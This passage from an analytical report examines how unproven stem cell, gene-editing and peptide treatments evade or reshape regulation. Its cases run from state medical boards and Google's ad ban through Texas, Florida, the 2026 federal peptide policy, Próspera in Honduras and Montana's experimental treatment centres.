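State medical boards seldom disciplined doctors over stem cell treatments. In 2017 Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate's health committee, asked the Federation of State Medical Boards for advice on stem cell clinics, and the federation surveyed its members. Of the 51 boards that responded, 17 had investigated complaints about stem cell or regenerative treatments and eight had disciplined at least one doctor, although Turner and Knoepfler had found 570 clinics a year earlier. The survey didn't count individual doctors, so it doesn't show how often they were disciplined, and it predates much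 of the growth in the trade.

The federation told boards to use clinics' websites as evidence and to consider investigating doctors who receive FDA warning letters. Its standard was looser than ISSCR's. A doctor could offer an unproven treatment once accepted ones had failed, if the treatment had "a basis in theory or peer-acknowledged practice". A doctor whose peers all run similar clinics might meet that test.

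When boards did act, the penalties could be small. The Star Tribune's *Stem-cell therapy, with a growing market, comes under a microscope* reported that Minnesota's board reprimanded a pain specialist after complaints that his clinic made unproven marketing claims and paid recruiters for each patient they brought in. *State Medical Boards*, on Knoepfler's blog The Niche, put the fine at $13,000. Turner later found a median price of $4,000 per treatment, so the fine was about the income from three treatments.

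California's board announced a task force on stem cell providers in November 2018 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Lawsuit Highlights State Role in Regulating Regenerative Medicine*, 2019). Knoepfler later wrote on The Niche that the board was "slowly failing" on the problem and not cooperating enough with other agencies.

Underfunding explains part of the inaction. *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (Quinton, 2026) covers all physician discipline, not only stem cell cases. Georgia's board receives thousands of complaints a year but issued 28 disciplinary orders against physicians in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. In those three years it sanctioned only eight doctors for substandard care. The state keeps at least half of the licence fees the board collects. The board's director wanted to increase the staff from 44 to 71, partly to inspect clinics, but lawmakers approved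 only a medical director and one inspector.

Georgia is an extreme case, ranking next to last among the states for serious discipline. The rate in Ohio, which ranks first, is five times higher. But every board depends largely on complaints, and stem cell clinics may generate few, because a patient whose knee still hurts after an injection may attribute the pain to the original knee problem. The Federation of State Medical Boards pointed out that doctors had no duty to report injuries from treatments given outside trials. Some states have preferred disclosure to discipline. Texas, for example, requires doctors to warn patients that such treatments fall outside conventional medicine.

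### Google's advertising ban

Most clinics find their patients online, which gives search engines and other intermediaries some control over the trade. In September 2019 Google announced that it would stop accepting advertisements for speculative and experimental treatments. Google's *Update to Healthcare and medicines policy (October 2019)* (2019) applied the ban worldwide, to treatments and products such as stem cell therapy, gene therapy and do-it-yourself genetic engineering kits. Google (2019) included even treatments that had a basis in science and some early clinical experience but too little formal testing for widespread use.

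ISSCR's president welcomed Google's ban, which ISSCR (2019) called "a much-needed and welcome step". Others were uneasy that Google was making the rule. The American Medical Association asked Google to publish its vetting process and standard of evidence, according to Advisory Board (2019), a health care research firm. One critic called the company a "quasi regulator". Some observers expected the ban to have no financial effect on clinics.

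Knoepfler tested the ban soon after it began, and gave it a B in The Niche's *My B grade to Google on early test*. Searches that paired "stem cells" with stroke, lung disease or baldness brought up no clinic advertisements, but searches about erectile dysfunction still brought up many advertisements for unproven treatments. The ban also did not cover unpaid search results. In The Niche's *Google gets it dangerously wrong on stem cell side effects* (2022), Knoepfler showed a search in which a Caribbean clinic ranked third, below the American Cancer Society and the Dana-Farber cancer centre. A Minnesota clinic ranked above the Mayo Clinic.

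Google later relaxed the rule. California's state stem cell agency, CIRM, asked in *Google eases ban on ads for stem cell therapies* whether clinics would now find it easier to lure patients into paying for bad treatments. Google's current policy, *Speculative and experimental medical treatment, cell therapies, and gene therapies*, keeps the general ban but allows some promotion of cell and gene therapies in the United States, whose clinics had helped prompt the ban. A private company, unlike any regulator, can impose a rule worldwide within weeks, but it can loosen the rule just as easily.

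None of these efforts visibly reduced the number of clinics. *Unproven stem cell interventions*, a 2021 paper, concluded that efforts within individual countries had modest effects and estimated that the number of American clinics had risen to about 1,000 by 2019. Turner's much higher count was for March 2021, 17 months after Google's ban took effect. The counts can't show whether the trade would have grown faster without the guidelines, reprimands and advertising rules, but they do show that a profitable clinic could operate despite all of them.

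### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico

Most gene therapy alters cells in a living patient, and the change ends with that patient. Heritable editing has higher stakes because it alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell. The change can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the child's own eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

Mitochondrial replacement is a related technique. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. To keep a mother from passing on a mitochondrial disease, doctors replace the main DNA in a donor's egg with the mother's, so the child has DNA from three people.

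American doctors cannot lawfully offer either technique to patients. A clinical trial needs the FDA's permission, and Congress has for years forbidden the agency to consider any trial application that involves embryos with heritable modifications. But no federal statute explicitly bans the research, as Foong notes in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a May 2025 talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

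John Zhang, a fertility doctor based in New York, got around this barrier by completing the procedure in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. He treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal mitochondrial disease, and their son was born in April 2016. The FDA's public response was an August 2017 letter telling Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States. The case was plainly jurisdiction shopping, and the agency had little power over what he had done abroad.

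The couple had a strong medical reason for mitochondrial replacement, but its use then spread beyond such cases. The ISSCR would allow the technique only in strictly regulated studies, for patients at high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease when no other treatment is acceptable. It advises against using it for unexplained infertility. One pilot trial of 30 patients of advanced maternal age found no rise in pregnancy rates, and a second trial, of 25 patients, was not randomised.

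Clinics in countries without regulation now offer the procedure routinely, according to Emma McDonald Kennedy's November 2026 summary of an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. She adds that fertility doctors have long promoted it, without evidence, for uses beyond mitochondrial disease.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and said that a third edited embryo existed. He had tried to make the girls, who did not have HIV, resistant to it. He chose to make the announcement at an international summit on gene editing, where he might have hoped for other scientists' approval, but many of them condemned him.

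China imprisoned him for three years and changed the law, according to Foong. He is now free and continues his gene editing research without government support. He says the children are healthy, but nobody has verified this.

Professional disapproval did not stop He Jiankui, partly because he worked in secret, though some American scientists knew of his plans. ISSCR now encourages researchers to report suspected misuse of embryo editing to regulators, funders, licensing bodies and academic societies. That could give a society early warning of a rogue experiment, but it relies on colleagues being willing to report one another.

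### Preventive and its backers

The next known attempt after that of He Jiankui, a university scientist, came from a company. In November, Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco startup, was working toward the birth of a child from an edited embryo. Its backers included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company had been looking for places where the law allows embryo editing, reportedly including the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the conversations told the Journal that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part.

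Preventive's own account put research first. Its founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced about $30 million in funding at the end of October 2025. He said the public-benefit company would study whether heritable editing can be done safely and responsibly, with the aim of preventing disease, and would not rush to use the technique. Both accounts may be true, since a company can study safety for years and still want a birth at the end. They differ on how close that birth is, which outsiders cannot check.

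The wealthy people in this case, Altman and Armstrong, are funders. Nothing in the Journal's report suggests that either wanted an edited child of his own, or that the couple were rich. The investors' money would pay for the experiment, and other families might eventually benefit if Preventive succeeded. The investors therefore differ from a patient who buys a private dose, but this does not reduce the risk to the first child.

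### The call for a moratorium

Three organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing in May 2025, before Preventive was publicly known. ISCT, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, published the call in the journal *Cytotherapy*. They repeated it that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, in response to news reports about commercial efforts.

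The groups have a shared interest to protect, because their members develop gene therapies for living patients and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against that work too. ISCT says so openly. This interest does not make their arguments wrong, and the safety argument is the strongest of them.

An editing tool may cut DNA in the wrong place (an off-target effect), and it may change only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism). A laboratory can test only a few cells from an early embryo without harming it, and those cells may look normal while others carry an error. ISCT and its partners want safety data from several generations of monkeys before anyone edits a human embryo for birth. A rhesus monkey takes roughly four years to mature, so following two generations to adulthood would take most of the ten years.

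Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, add that few families need the technique. Some diseases appear only when a child inherits a faulty gene from both parents. If each parent carries one faulty copy, about one embryo in four will develop the disease, and doctors can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Testing cannot help the rare couples in which both parents have the disease, because every embryo will have it too. Smith and Hunt also fear eugenics and greater inequality, and want society to reach a consensus before anyone proceeds.

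In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), Knoepfler takes a narrower position, supporting a temporary moratorium on births from edited embryos but opposing a ban on laboratory work. He was responding to research from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, which had used base editing, a more precise form of gene editing, on human embryos. Egli was quoted as saying that scientists should supply the data and then let others take over the discussion, but Knoepfler wanted scientists deeply involved in it. Other critics oppose embryo editing even in the laboratory.

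The case against a ten-year moratorium is that many of the couples whom embryo testing cannot help would be too old to have children by the time it ended. A fixed term also isn't tied to the evidence, which might become convincing sooner or remain poor for decades. ISSCR sets no date. It calls any attempt premature for now, but would consider the first uses case by case once scientists had resolved the safety problems and governments had set up oversight. This rule is better in principle because it depends on what researchers learn, but a date is easier to enforce because nobody can go ahead by declaring that the conditions have been met.

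Critics of a pause can also point to three-person IVF. The American prohibition did not end the practice, and clinics abroad now sell it with less oversight than a US trial would have had. The same could happen with embryo editing, though a moratorium would probably still slow it down. Clinics adopted three-person IVF after doctors had shown that it could produce a baby, and a pause would delay doctors in showing the same for embryo editing.

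According to Foong's summary of his May 2025 talk, Greely saw little urgency because he thought embryo editing would not reach the clinic soon, given that it lacked a good use, faced political resistance and offered little financial incentive. Preventive received its $30 million within six months of the talk. His first two reasons still hold, but the third matters less when investors will pay for research that may never earn a profit.

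### Whom a society can restrain

A university scientist needs grants from public agencies, clearance from an ethics committee, journals willing to publish the work, and references and materials from colleagues. A professional society can reach the people who provide all of these, many of whom are its members. When it condemns an experiment, a scientist who goes ahead risks their career. ISCT and its partners call for this kind of pressure when they ask regulators, funding agencies, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside the rules.

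A privately funded company can do without most of that approval. Preventive can pay its scientists from its $30 million without applying for a public grant, and it can keep its results private. Its investors made their fortunes in software and finance, so a medical journal's refusal to publish would do them little harm. Stem cell clinics could also do without such approval, because their income came directly from patients.

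Professional societies still have some influence over the people an embryo-editing company must hire. Editing an embryo and bringing it to birth takes gene-editing specialists, embryologists and a fertility laboratory, and many of the staff may want to work elsewhere afterwards. A company that hopes to sell its technique widely will also need other scientists to believe its safety data. This pressure is weakest when a small team wants only one birth, in a country whose government does not object.

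Denying recognition works only after the fact, when the child already exists. In ordinary medicine, parents often consent to risky treatment for a sick child because leaving the child untreated would be worse. An embryo is not yet a patient in that sense, and many couples could choose a different embryo or decide not to proceed. An edited child cannot consent and would carry any error for life. Some errors might appear only in middle age or in the next generation, which is why ISSCR wants follow-up over several generations. But the child, once grown, could refuse to take part, and a startup might close before the follow-up ends.

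## Influential patients and looser rules in Texas, Florida and Washington

A person who wants an unproven treatment can sometimes get the rule against it changed, though this takes influence more than money. In 2011 the governor of Texas had a stem cell treatment and pressed his state's medical board to support the field. In 2026 the US health secretary, who had used an unapproved drug called BPC-157 for a muscle injury, announced that pharmacies making it would not face federal enforcement. The governor's success lasted only months because he had no power over the FDA, which the secretary oversees.

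### Rick Perry and Celltex

During Governor Rick Perry's spinal surgery in July 2011, his surgeon, Stanley Jones, injected him with stem cells. Jones was a longtime friend of Perry's, according to Courthouse News, and co-founded a Houston company, Celltex Therapeutics, with David Eller. Celltex took fat from a customer's abdomen, multiplied the stem cells in a laboratory and stored them for later use, according to Scientific American's *Stem-Cell Therapy Takes Off in Texas*.

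Jones had been injected with his own stem cells in Japan because South Korea did not allow the injection. He called Perry from Korea to say that he was "seeing miracles". By Jones's account in The Texas Tribune, Perry promised to help commercialise the procedure in Texas so that sick people would not have to fly to Panama, Japan or Russia. He also promised to work with the Texas Medical Board to have the treatment permitted but properly regulated.

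Perry wrote to the board that July about the "revolutionary potential" of adult stem cells, according to *Adult stem cell procedure used on Perry could face restrictions* (Los Angeles Times, 2011). In August, Jones and a state representative, Rick Hardcastle, each emailed Linda Gage-White at the board about ethical review of stem cell research. CIRCARE, a research-ethics group, lists both messages in its archive.

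Scientists wrote to the medical board too. Scientific American reported that Mary Ellen Weber of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center warned that the risks "may be delayed and permanent" and asked for a review board to examine any such procedure. The medical board included such a review in the rules it adopted on April 13, 2012, which let doctors give patients adult stem cells if a review board had approved the procedure.

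FDA inspectors spent ten days at Celltex that month. They found poor record-keeping and unsterile laboratory conditions, according to CultureMap Houston's *Controversial Sugar Land stem cell lab to fight FDA warning*. On September 24 the agency sent Celltex a warning letter. It considered the laboratory-grown cells more than minimally manipulated, and therefore a drug that Celltex had no licence to sell.

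The Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem Cell Controversy #1* reports that the FDA also wrote to Texas Applied Biomedical Services, the review board that had approved Celltex's activities. The letter mentioned unapproved research on children, though *Arthritis Foundation Sell Out To Stem Cell Clinic Celltex?* (2015) says this may not have involved Celltex. The Texas rules therefore relied mainly on review boards as a safeguard, and such boards could themselves fall short of federal standards.

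Celltex had signed up about 230 clients by the time the FDA stepped in. It disputed the FDA's view of the law but stopped treating patients in the United States. On January 25, 2013, it told customers by e-mail that it would send them to Mexico for treatment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Controversial Stem-Cell Company Moves Treatment Out of the United States*. Some Texans then had to make the trip abroad that Perry had wanted to spare them.

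The letter and the e-mails are good evidence that Perry, Jones and Hardcastle lobbied the board. Gaffney (2012), in *Texas Approves New Stem Cell Therapies, Setting up Possible FDA Showdown*, cites a New York Times report that Perry led the push for the rules. The evidence about his motives is weaker. Eller told Courthouse News that Perry had promised to "get a law passed in Texas to make it legal", but Eller was a business partner recalling a private conversation. He also remembered the treatment being legal for a year and a half, although the FDA's letter came only five months after the board's rules.

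Courthouse News says Perry helped pass legislation because his recovery had impressed him. That order is doubtful, since the legislature finished its 2011 sessions in June, before the operation. Perry's state technology fund had also pledged millions of dollars to adult stem cell research before Jones called from Korea, so the treatment may have strengthened a belief Perry already held.

### What Texas and Florida now allow

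Texas passed a broader law in 2017, and Florida followed in 2025 with a looser one.

| | Texas, House Bill 810 (2017) | Florida, Senate Bill 1768 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with a terminal illness or severe chronic disease whose doctor finds approved options unavailable or unlikely to help | People who need orthopaedic treatment, wound care or pain management |
| Treatment | Adult stem cells that researchers are already testing in a clinical trial | Stem cells without FDA approval, but none from an aborted fetus or embryo |
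| Setting | A hospital, surgery centre or medical school | A doctor's practice, with cells from an accredited facility that has registered with the FDA |
| Safeguards | Informed consent and a review board | Signed consent, and a notice to patients and in advertisements that the FDA has not approved the treatment |

The Texas law covers very sick people who cannot get into a clinical trial. Florida lets doctors treat conditions such as a sore knee, even if nobody is testing the treatment. Most American stem cell businesses already claimed to relieve pain, and Florida has now legalised that use as far as a state can. Montana has since allowed wider access through licensed centres for experimental treatment.

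The Texas and Florida laws do not change the FDA's authority. A state can choose not to punish its own doctors, but it cannot approve a drug, and federal law prevails where state and federal law conflict. Registering a facility with the FDA does not mean the agency has approved the facility's products. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 created an exception for some patients with life-threatening illnesses, but the two state laws go well beyond it.

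The conflict is clearest in Florida, where federal trial courts must follow the Eleventh Circuit's 2021 ruling against US Stem Cell. A clinic there that uses enzymes to extract cells from fat would still be making an unapproved drug, whatever notice it gave the patient. Texas is in a different circuit, but the same federal regulation applies there, and the FDA applied it to Celltex.

The state laws may matter more in practice than this suggests, because they reduce the risk that a medical board will discipline a doctor who follows them. That leaves the FDA as the main threat, and it took only two clinic businesses to court during the stem cell boom. Even so, the Texas law did not immediately move Celltex's treatments back from Mexico. The Scientist's *Texas Stem Cell Law Opens Door for Controversial Treatments* describes the company treating mostly American customers at Galenia, a hospital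 there, for conditions including kidney failure and the nerve disease ALS.

### Peptides and how people bought them

Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and many carry signals in the body. Insulin is a peptide, and so are the active ingredients of the FDA-approved weight-loss drugs. The FDA has not approved the peptides in the 2026 dispute, which wellness influencers and some doctors recommend for healing injuries, building muscle or living longer.

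Many users ordered peptide vials online from Chinese manufacturers without seeing a doctor. Sellers labelled them "for research use only" because the FDA does not regulate research chemicals. *5 Things to Know About the FDA's Peptide Reversal* (Atta, 2026) reports that laboratory tests of such products found dangerous bacteria, heavy metals and doses well below those on the label. American wellness businesses sold peptides too. Gary Brecka, a podcaster and supporter of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda, charged $375 for a nasal spray containing BPC-157.

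Other buyers used compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients. *Use of untested 'Wolverine' peptide backed by RFK Jr. on the rise* (Lapid, 2026) describes a study in which these pharmacies and gray-market sellers were the most common sources of BPC-157. The FDA does not review compounded drugs before sale, so the law limits their ingredients. DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026) explains that a pharmacy may use an ingredient only if it is part of an approved drug, has a quality standard in the US Pharmacopeia, or appears on an FDA list. The disputed peptides did not meet any of these conditions.

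In 2023 the FDA put more than a dozen peptides on a list of substances that pharmacies should not compound, citing risks of allergic reactions, kidney damage and tumour growth. Kennedy promised to reverse this. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he wanted people to be able to buy peptides from "ethical suppliers", according to Mondaq's *FDA signals potentially evolving stance toward compounding of certain peptides*. In April the FDA announced it would take 12 peptides off the 2023 list, though The National Law Review points out that this did not by itself allow pharmacies to make them.

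### The July votes

The FDA then asked its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, whether to add seven peptides to the list of permitted ingredients. FDA scientists advised against all seven. They had found five human studies of BPC-157, all short and small, and none of TB-500. They could not be sure what the products were, because sellers used the same name for different chemical forms.

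The panel met on July 23 and 24 and backed six of the seven. DLA Piper gives these figures without abstentions. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports a 7–5 vote on MOTS-c.

| Peptide | Proposed use | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis, tissue healing | 8–6 |
| KPV | Wound healing, inflammation | 8–6 |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | 8–6 |
| MOTS-c | Obesity, osteoporosis, insulin resistance | 8–6 |
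| Epitalon | Ageing | 7–4 |
| Semax | Cognitive and neurological conditions | 8–5 |
| Emideltide | Various | 6–7 |

The panel's make-up probably decided the result. According to *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (Vohnoutka, 2026), Kennedy's office had nominated eight new members before the meeting, and six of them had sold peptide products. All six voted for BPC-157. The only other votes in favour came from a compounding pharmacist and a pharmacy executive, so without the six the panel would have voted six to two against it.

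The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs and which includes the FDA, replied that every member had passed the usual ethics review. PBS News' *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access* (2026) notes that the FDA also added several academics without industry ties in the week of the meeting. Members with academic backgrounds mostly voted no. The Partnership for Safe Medicines has since petitioned the FDA to disregard the votes, arguing that HHS broke federal law on advisory committees and ethics when it rebuilt the panel.

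### A policy of not enforcing the rule

HHS first wanted the FDA to write a regulation adding the peptides to the permitted list. FDA officials replied that their scientists would not support a rule calling the peptides safe, according to anonymous sources familiar with the discussions cited in *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (Perrone, 2026). HHS then chose enforcement discretion, which left the existing rule in place and required no finding that the peptides were safe.

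Kennedy signed HHS's notice, *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), and the department filed it on October 28. In it, HHS says that it does not intend to act against licensed pharmacies, licensed doctors or federal facilities that compound the six peptides while the FDA works on a permanent list. HHS called the policy a draft and took comments for two weeks after publication.

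The policy has conditions, some of which FDA staff suggested. Each patient needs a prescription, and the ingredients must come from FDA-registered factories. Pharmacies must verify the peptides' chemical identity and collect reports of side effects. HHS can withdraw the policy if a safety problem appears. HHS gave no end date, according to *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026), a notice from the pharmacists' association NCPA.

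Kennedy promised the change in public and put his name to it, but the influence of companies is harder to establish. *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) found that four outside groups met White House reviewers about the draft in the week before HHS filed it. They included the telehealth company Hims & Hers and a trade group for compounding pharmacies, but also a consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest. The records list who asked for a meeting, but nobody has shown that any meeting changed the text.

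The claim that Kennedy acted because he had used BPC-157 is also only an inference. He had long pushed to lift the restrictions, and he had already been able to get the drug without a new policy.

On a podcast in 2025 he said, "If you want to take an experimental drug, you can do that." Perry had likewise received his stem cells before the Texas board changed its rules. The looser rules mainly gave other people access to treatment that both men had already received.

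### Whether a legal supply is better

Kennedy's podcast remark is a simple argument from freedom, that adults may take risks with their own bodies. But patients need information to weigh those risks. G. Caleb Alexander, who studies prescription drugs at Johns Hopkins University, said that as a practising doctor he knew of no established dose for these peptides and no catalogue of side effects (Schwitzer, 2026, *As RFK Jr. pushes peptides, side effects are sidelined*).

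Supporters also complain that the official route is slow. A formal rule on the six peptides could have taken until 2028, according to Michigan Public's *FDA panel supports broadening access to peptides popular on the gray market* (2026), and full approval would require large trials that nobody has run. Alexander answers that legal sales make those trials less likely, because a company that can already sell a peptide has little reason to pay for a test it might fail.

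The argument about supply is stronger, because people are already injecting vials sold online. KSL's *Peptides could soon be easier to get in the United States* reports that Hal Mohammed, a panel member and the chief medical officer of a chain of men's health clinics, said the danger was the gray market, not the regulated pharmacy. A pharmacy that tests its ingredients should sell fewer contaminated or mislabelled vials, but those tests cannot show whether pure BPC-157 heals tendons or promotes tumour growth.

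It is also unclear whether buyers will switch to compounding pharmacies. Online sellers still operate and don't require a prescription, and several panel members saw no evidence that legal compounding would reduce online sales. Pharmacies may also struggle to get the ingredients. DLA Piper reports that suppliers of several of the peptides could not yet provide large quantities of material that met the legal requirements.

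State pharmacy boards are the main overseers of compounding. FDA officials told the panel that they had no authority over those boards, and Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* raises the question of whether state regulators can police the market. Some states may not want to follow the federal government in tolerating peptide sales. Alabama's attorney general obtained a restraining order against a peptide seller in November 2025, and New York bars sales to minors of peptides marketed for muscle building or weight loss. A peptide pharmacy that the federal government tolerates could therefore still face state enforcement, unlike Celltex, which had its state's permission but lost to the federal government.

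The FDA's grace period for stem cell clinics is a discouraging precedent, even though it had a deadline. The peptide policy has no deadline and does not require trials. Pharmacies must collect side-effect reports, but these may not settle whether a peptide caused an injury. Users of BPC-157 and similar drugs have complained of migraines, eye pain and fatigue, and Maxmen (2026), in *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them*, warns that wider access may make it harder to learn whether the drugs caused these symptoms.

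## Experimental treatment in Próspera and Montana

When the FDA stopped Celltex from treating patients in Texas, the company sent them to Mexico. Niklas Anzinger, a technology entrepreneur who invests in longevity companies, worked abroad first and then in the United States. He built a community for such companies in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán where a clinic sells experimental gene and stem cell therapies. He then helped write a law that lets licensed centres in Montana sell drugs the FDA has not approved, although he told the Missoulian newspaper, "I have no ties to Montana" (excerpted in MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law*, 2026).

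### Self-governing zones in Honduras

In 2011, Honduras began trying to attract investors by setting up semi-independent territories. Its Supreme Court struck down the first version in October 2012. Two months later, Congress dismissed four of the judges. In 2013, it amended the constitution and created a new kind of zone called a ZEDE, from the Spanish for "zone for employment and economic development". A ZEDE could set its own taxes, run its own courts and write most of its own civil and commercial rules, but Honduran criminal law still applied. Honduras Próspera Inc., an American company, runs the best-known zone.

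Próspera has no agency like the FDA that judges each drug. A business in a regulated field such as medicine can follow the rules of a country on an approved list, or it can propose its own rules for the zone to accept. It must also carry liability insurance. The theory is that insurers will refuse to cover a reckless clinic and that injured patients can take the clinic to arbitration.

This gives a clinic a reason to avoid obvious injuries but much less reason to find out whether a treatment works, because a patient who pays for an ineffective injection has no injury to claim for. Slow harms are also hard to claim for, because a patient who falls ill five years later would have to connect the illness to the injection and then bring a case in a foreign zone that may no longer exist.

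### Minicircle's muscle gene

The most famous treatment sold in Próspera comes from Minicircle, a company based in Austin, Texas. A clinician injects small rings of DNA into the patient's abdominal fat. The rings carry the gene for follistatin, a protein that blocks myostatin, which limits muscle growth. Cells that take up the DNA should make extra follistatin for a year or two. The DNA is not meant to join the patient's chromosomes, so the effect should fade, and patients are not expected to pass the DNA on to their children.

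The injection costs about $25,000. Its best-known buyer is Bryan Johnson, who made his fortune in online payments and spends about $2 million a year trying to slow his ageing. He flew to Roatán for the injection in 2023 and later featured it in a Netflix documentary. When people hear of privileged early access, they tend to imagine a customer like Johnson, a rich man who buys an experimental treatment for his own body.

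The evidence for the treatment is thin. Follistatin builds muscle in mice and monkeys. In a trial reported in 2015, researchers in Ohio used a virus to carry the follistatin gene into the thigh muscles of six men with Becker muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Four of the men could then walk farther. But Minicircle uses a different carrier, injects the gene into fat instead of muscle, and sells the treatment to healthy people. Its own study had a few dozen volunteers and no placebo group. The company reported a small average gain in lean mass, which could have come from volunteers exercising more after joining a study about muscle.

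Johnson reported a higher level of follistatin in his blood, which suggests that the injection delivered a working gene. He also reported a slower pace of ageing, as estimated by a test. This is weak evidence that the therapy benefited him, because he also follows a strict diet, trains daily and takes dozens of other products, and nobody knows how well such test scores predict a longer life.

### What it costs to close a zone

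Many Hondurans saw the zones as a sale of national territory, and Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the law behind them. That December, Honduras Próspera filed a claim for about $10.8 billion under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The company argued that Honduras had broken its promise to give investors decades of legal stability. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

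A country can usually close a clinic, or a whole zone, for little more than the cost of enforcement. If an investor files a claim, the country may also have to pay compensation, in an amount set by arbitrators rather than its own courts. Honduras Próspera is seeking about a third of what the Honduran economy produces in a year. Arbitrators often award much less than investors ask for, but even a one-in-ten chance of losing the full amount has an expected cost of more than $1 billion. Even a government that wins will have paid lawyers for years. The company can also offer to drop the claim if the zone stays open, which gives it bargaining power that an ordinary clinic owner does not have.

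The case is before the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in August 2024, but a withdrawal does not end cases already filed, and the trade agreement lets investors use other arbitration rules. In 2026, under a new government, Honduras returned to ICSID. Its return may reassure other investors, and makes it easier for them to sue if a future government changes its policy on the zones.

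The investors' claim concerns the zone and its tax and legal privileges, not medicine. Honduras would probably risk far less by restricting one dangerous treatment, because the trade agreement gives governments some protection when they regulate evenhandedly for public health. But Honduras had handed the regulation of clinics to the zone, and to take it back, the government has to dismantle the arrangement that the investors say it guaranteed.

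Almost two years after the Supreme Court's ruling, a clinic in the zone was still selling gene and stem cell therapies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*. By then Anzinger had turned his attention to the United States. He told the magazine that Montana was a better model because it built on existing regulatory precedents.

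### Three Montana laws

Montana's first right-to-try law, in 2015, resembled those of other states. It covered terminally ill patients and required a drug to have completed Phase I and still be in an FDA-approved trial.

In 2023 State Senator Ken Bogner sponsored SB 422, which removed the terminal-illness condition. He told MIT Technology Review that he was already working on the bill when a pressure group, the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, contacted him and introduced him to people who helped draft it and testified for it. Bogner wanted more preventive medicine. Longevity advocates had another reason to support the bill, because regulators do not class ageing as a disease and a healthy person who wanted to slow it could never qualify under a law for the sick.

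The 2023 law set out who could have a drug but not how a clinic could sell one. Anzinger says he and several biotech companies, which he did not name, worked on a second bill to cover sales. It passed narrowly in April 2025, according to *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, an article from a longevity nonprofit.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) created a new type of health facility, the experimental treatment centre. A centre pays $10,000 to apply for a licence and $5,000 a year to renew it. The bill also loosened the earlier law in several ways that have attracted less notice:

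- Companies could previously charge patients the costs of a drug or of making it. Centres may now agree any price, and may take payment in digital currencies.
- A patient once had to consider all approved options, and now has only to have "evaluated other" ones.
- Consent forms used to have to mention that new or worse symptoms might result. The legislature deleted that instruction, though a form must still describe the best, worst and likeliest outcomes.
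- A medical board may not discipline a doctor solely for recommending or providing an experimental treatment.

The last change leaves Montana's medical board with little role. The law also bars state officials from blocking a patient's access to experimental treatment, so the health department's licensing rules are the main remaining state control.

### What counts as Phase I

Every treatment must still have completed Phase I, which may involve as few as ten healthy people. The old law also required the drug to remain in an FDA-approved trial. A developer can now instead offer a safety record documented by a "qualified medical institution". The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) defines this as an institution whose evidence matches what a successful Phase I trial would require. The institution must work under an internationally recognised regulator,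 or under one with "substantially equivalent" standards.

On paper, this second option does not let a treatment skip Phase I, though some accounts describe it that way. When a commenter asked for leeway with treatments that have no formal trial phase, the department answered that a treatment must have undergone Phase I. The option instead admits drugs that a company has tested abroad and never brought to the FDA.

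It is unclear which foreign regulators Montana would recognise. One commenter asked for a list, but the department declined to put one in the rules. To sell its follistatin injection in Montana, Minicircle would have to persuade a review board that its study was a completed Phase I trial and that oversight in Próspera was substantially equivalent to that of a recognised regulator. That would be hard to argue on the published evidence, but the board would decide, not the state.

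### The rules of July 2026

The department proposed its rules in April 2026, received more than 130 comments and published the final version on July 24, which took effect the next day. A summary of the draft by the law firm Duane Morris mentions two provisions that are not in the final rules, one for a board of at least four members and one about patients having "evaluated and attempted" approved treatments.

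| Subject | April draft | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Size of review board | At least four members | At least five |
| Board meetings | No minimum | At least monthly |
| Approved treatments | Patient has evaluated and attempted them | Patient has evaluated them |
| Physical examination | Within 12 months of the visit | Within 30 days |
| Harm that a centre must report within five days | Any adverse event | Serious adverse events |
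| Public annual report | Safety results | Safety and treatment results |
| Medical director | Residency in internal medicine and a year's Montana licence | A Montana licence in good standing |

The changes strengthen some protections and weaken others. A recent examination protects a patient whose disease is progressing, but a patient can now take an experimental drug without first trying an approved one.

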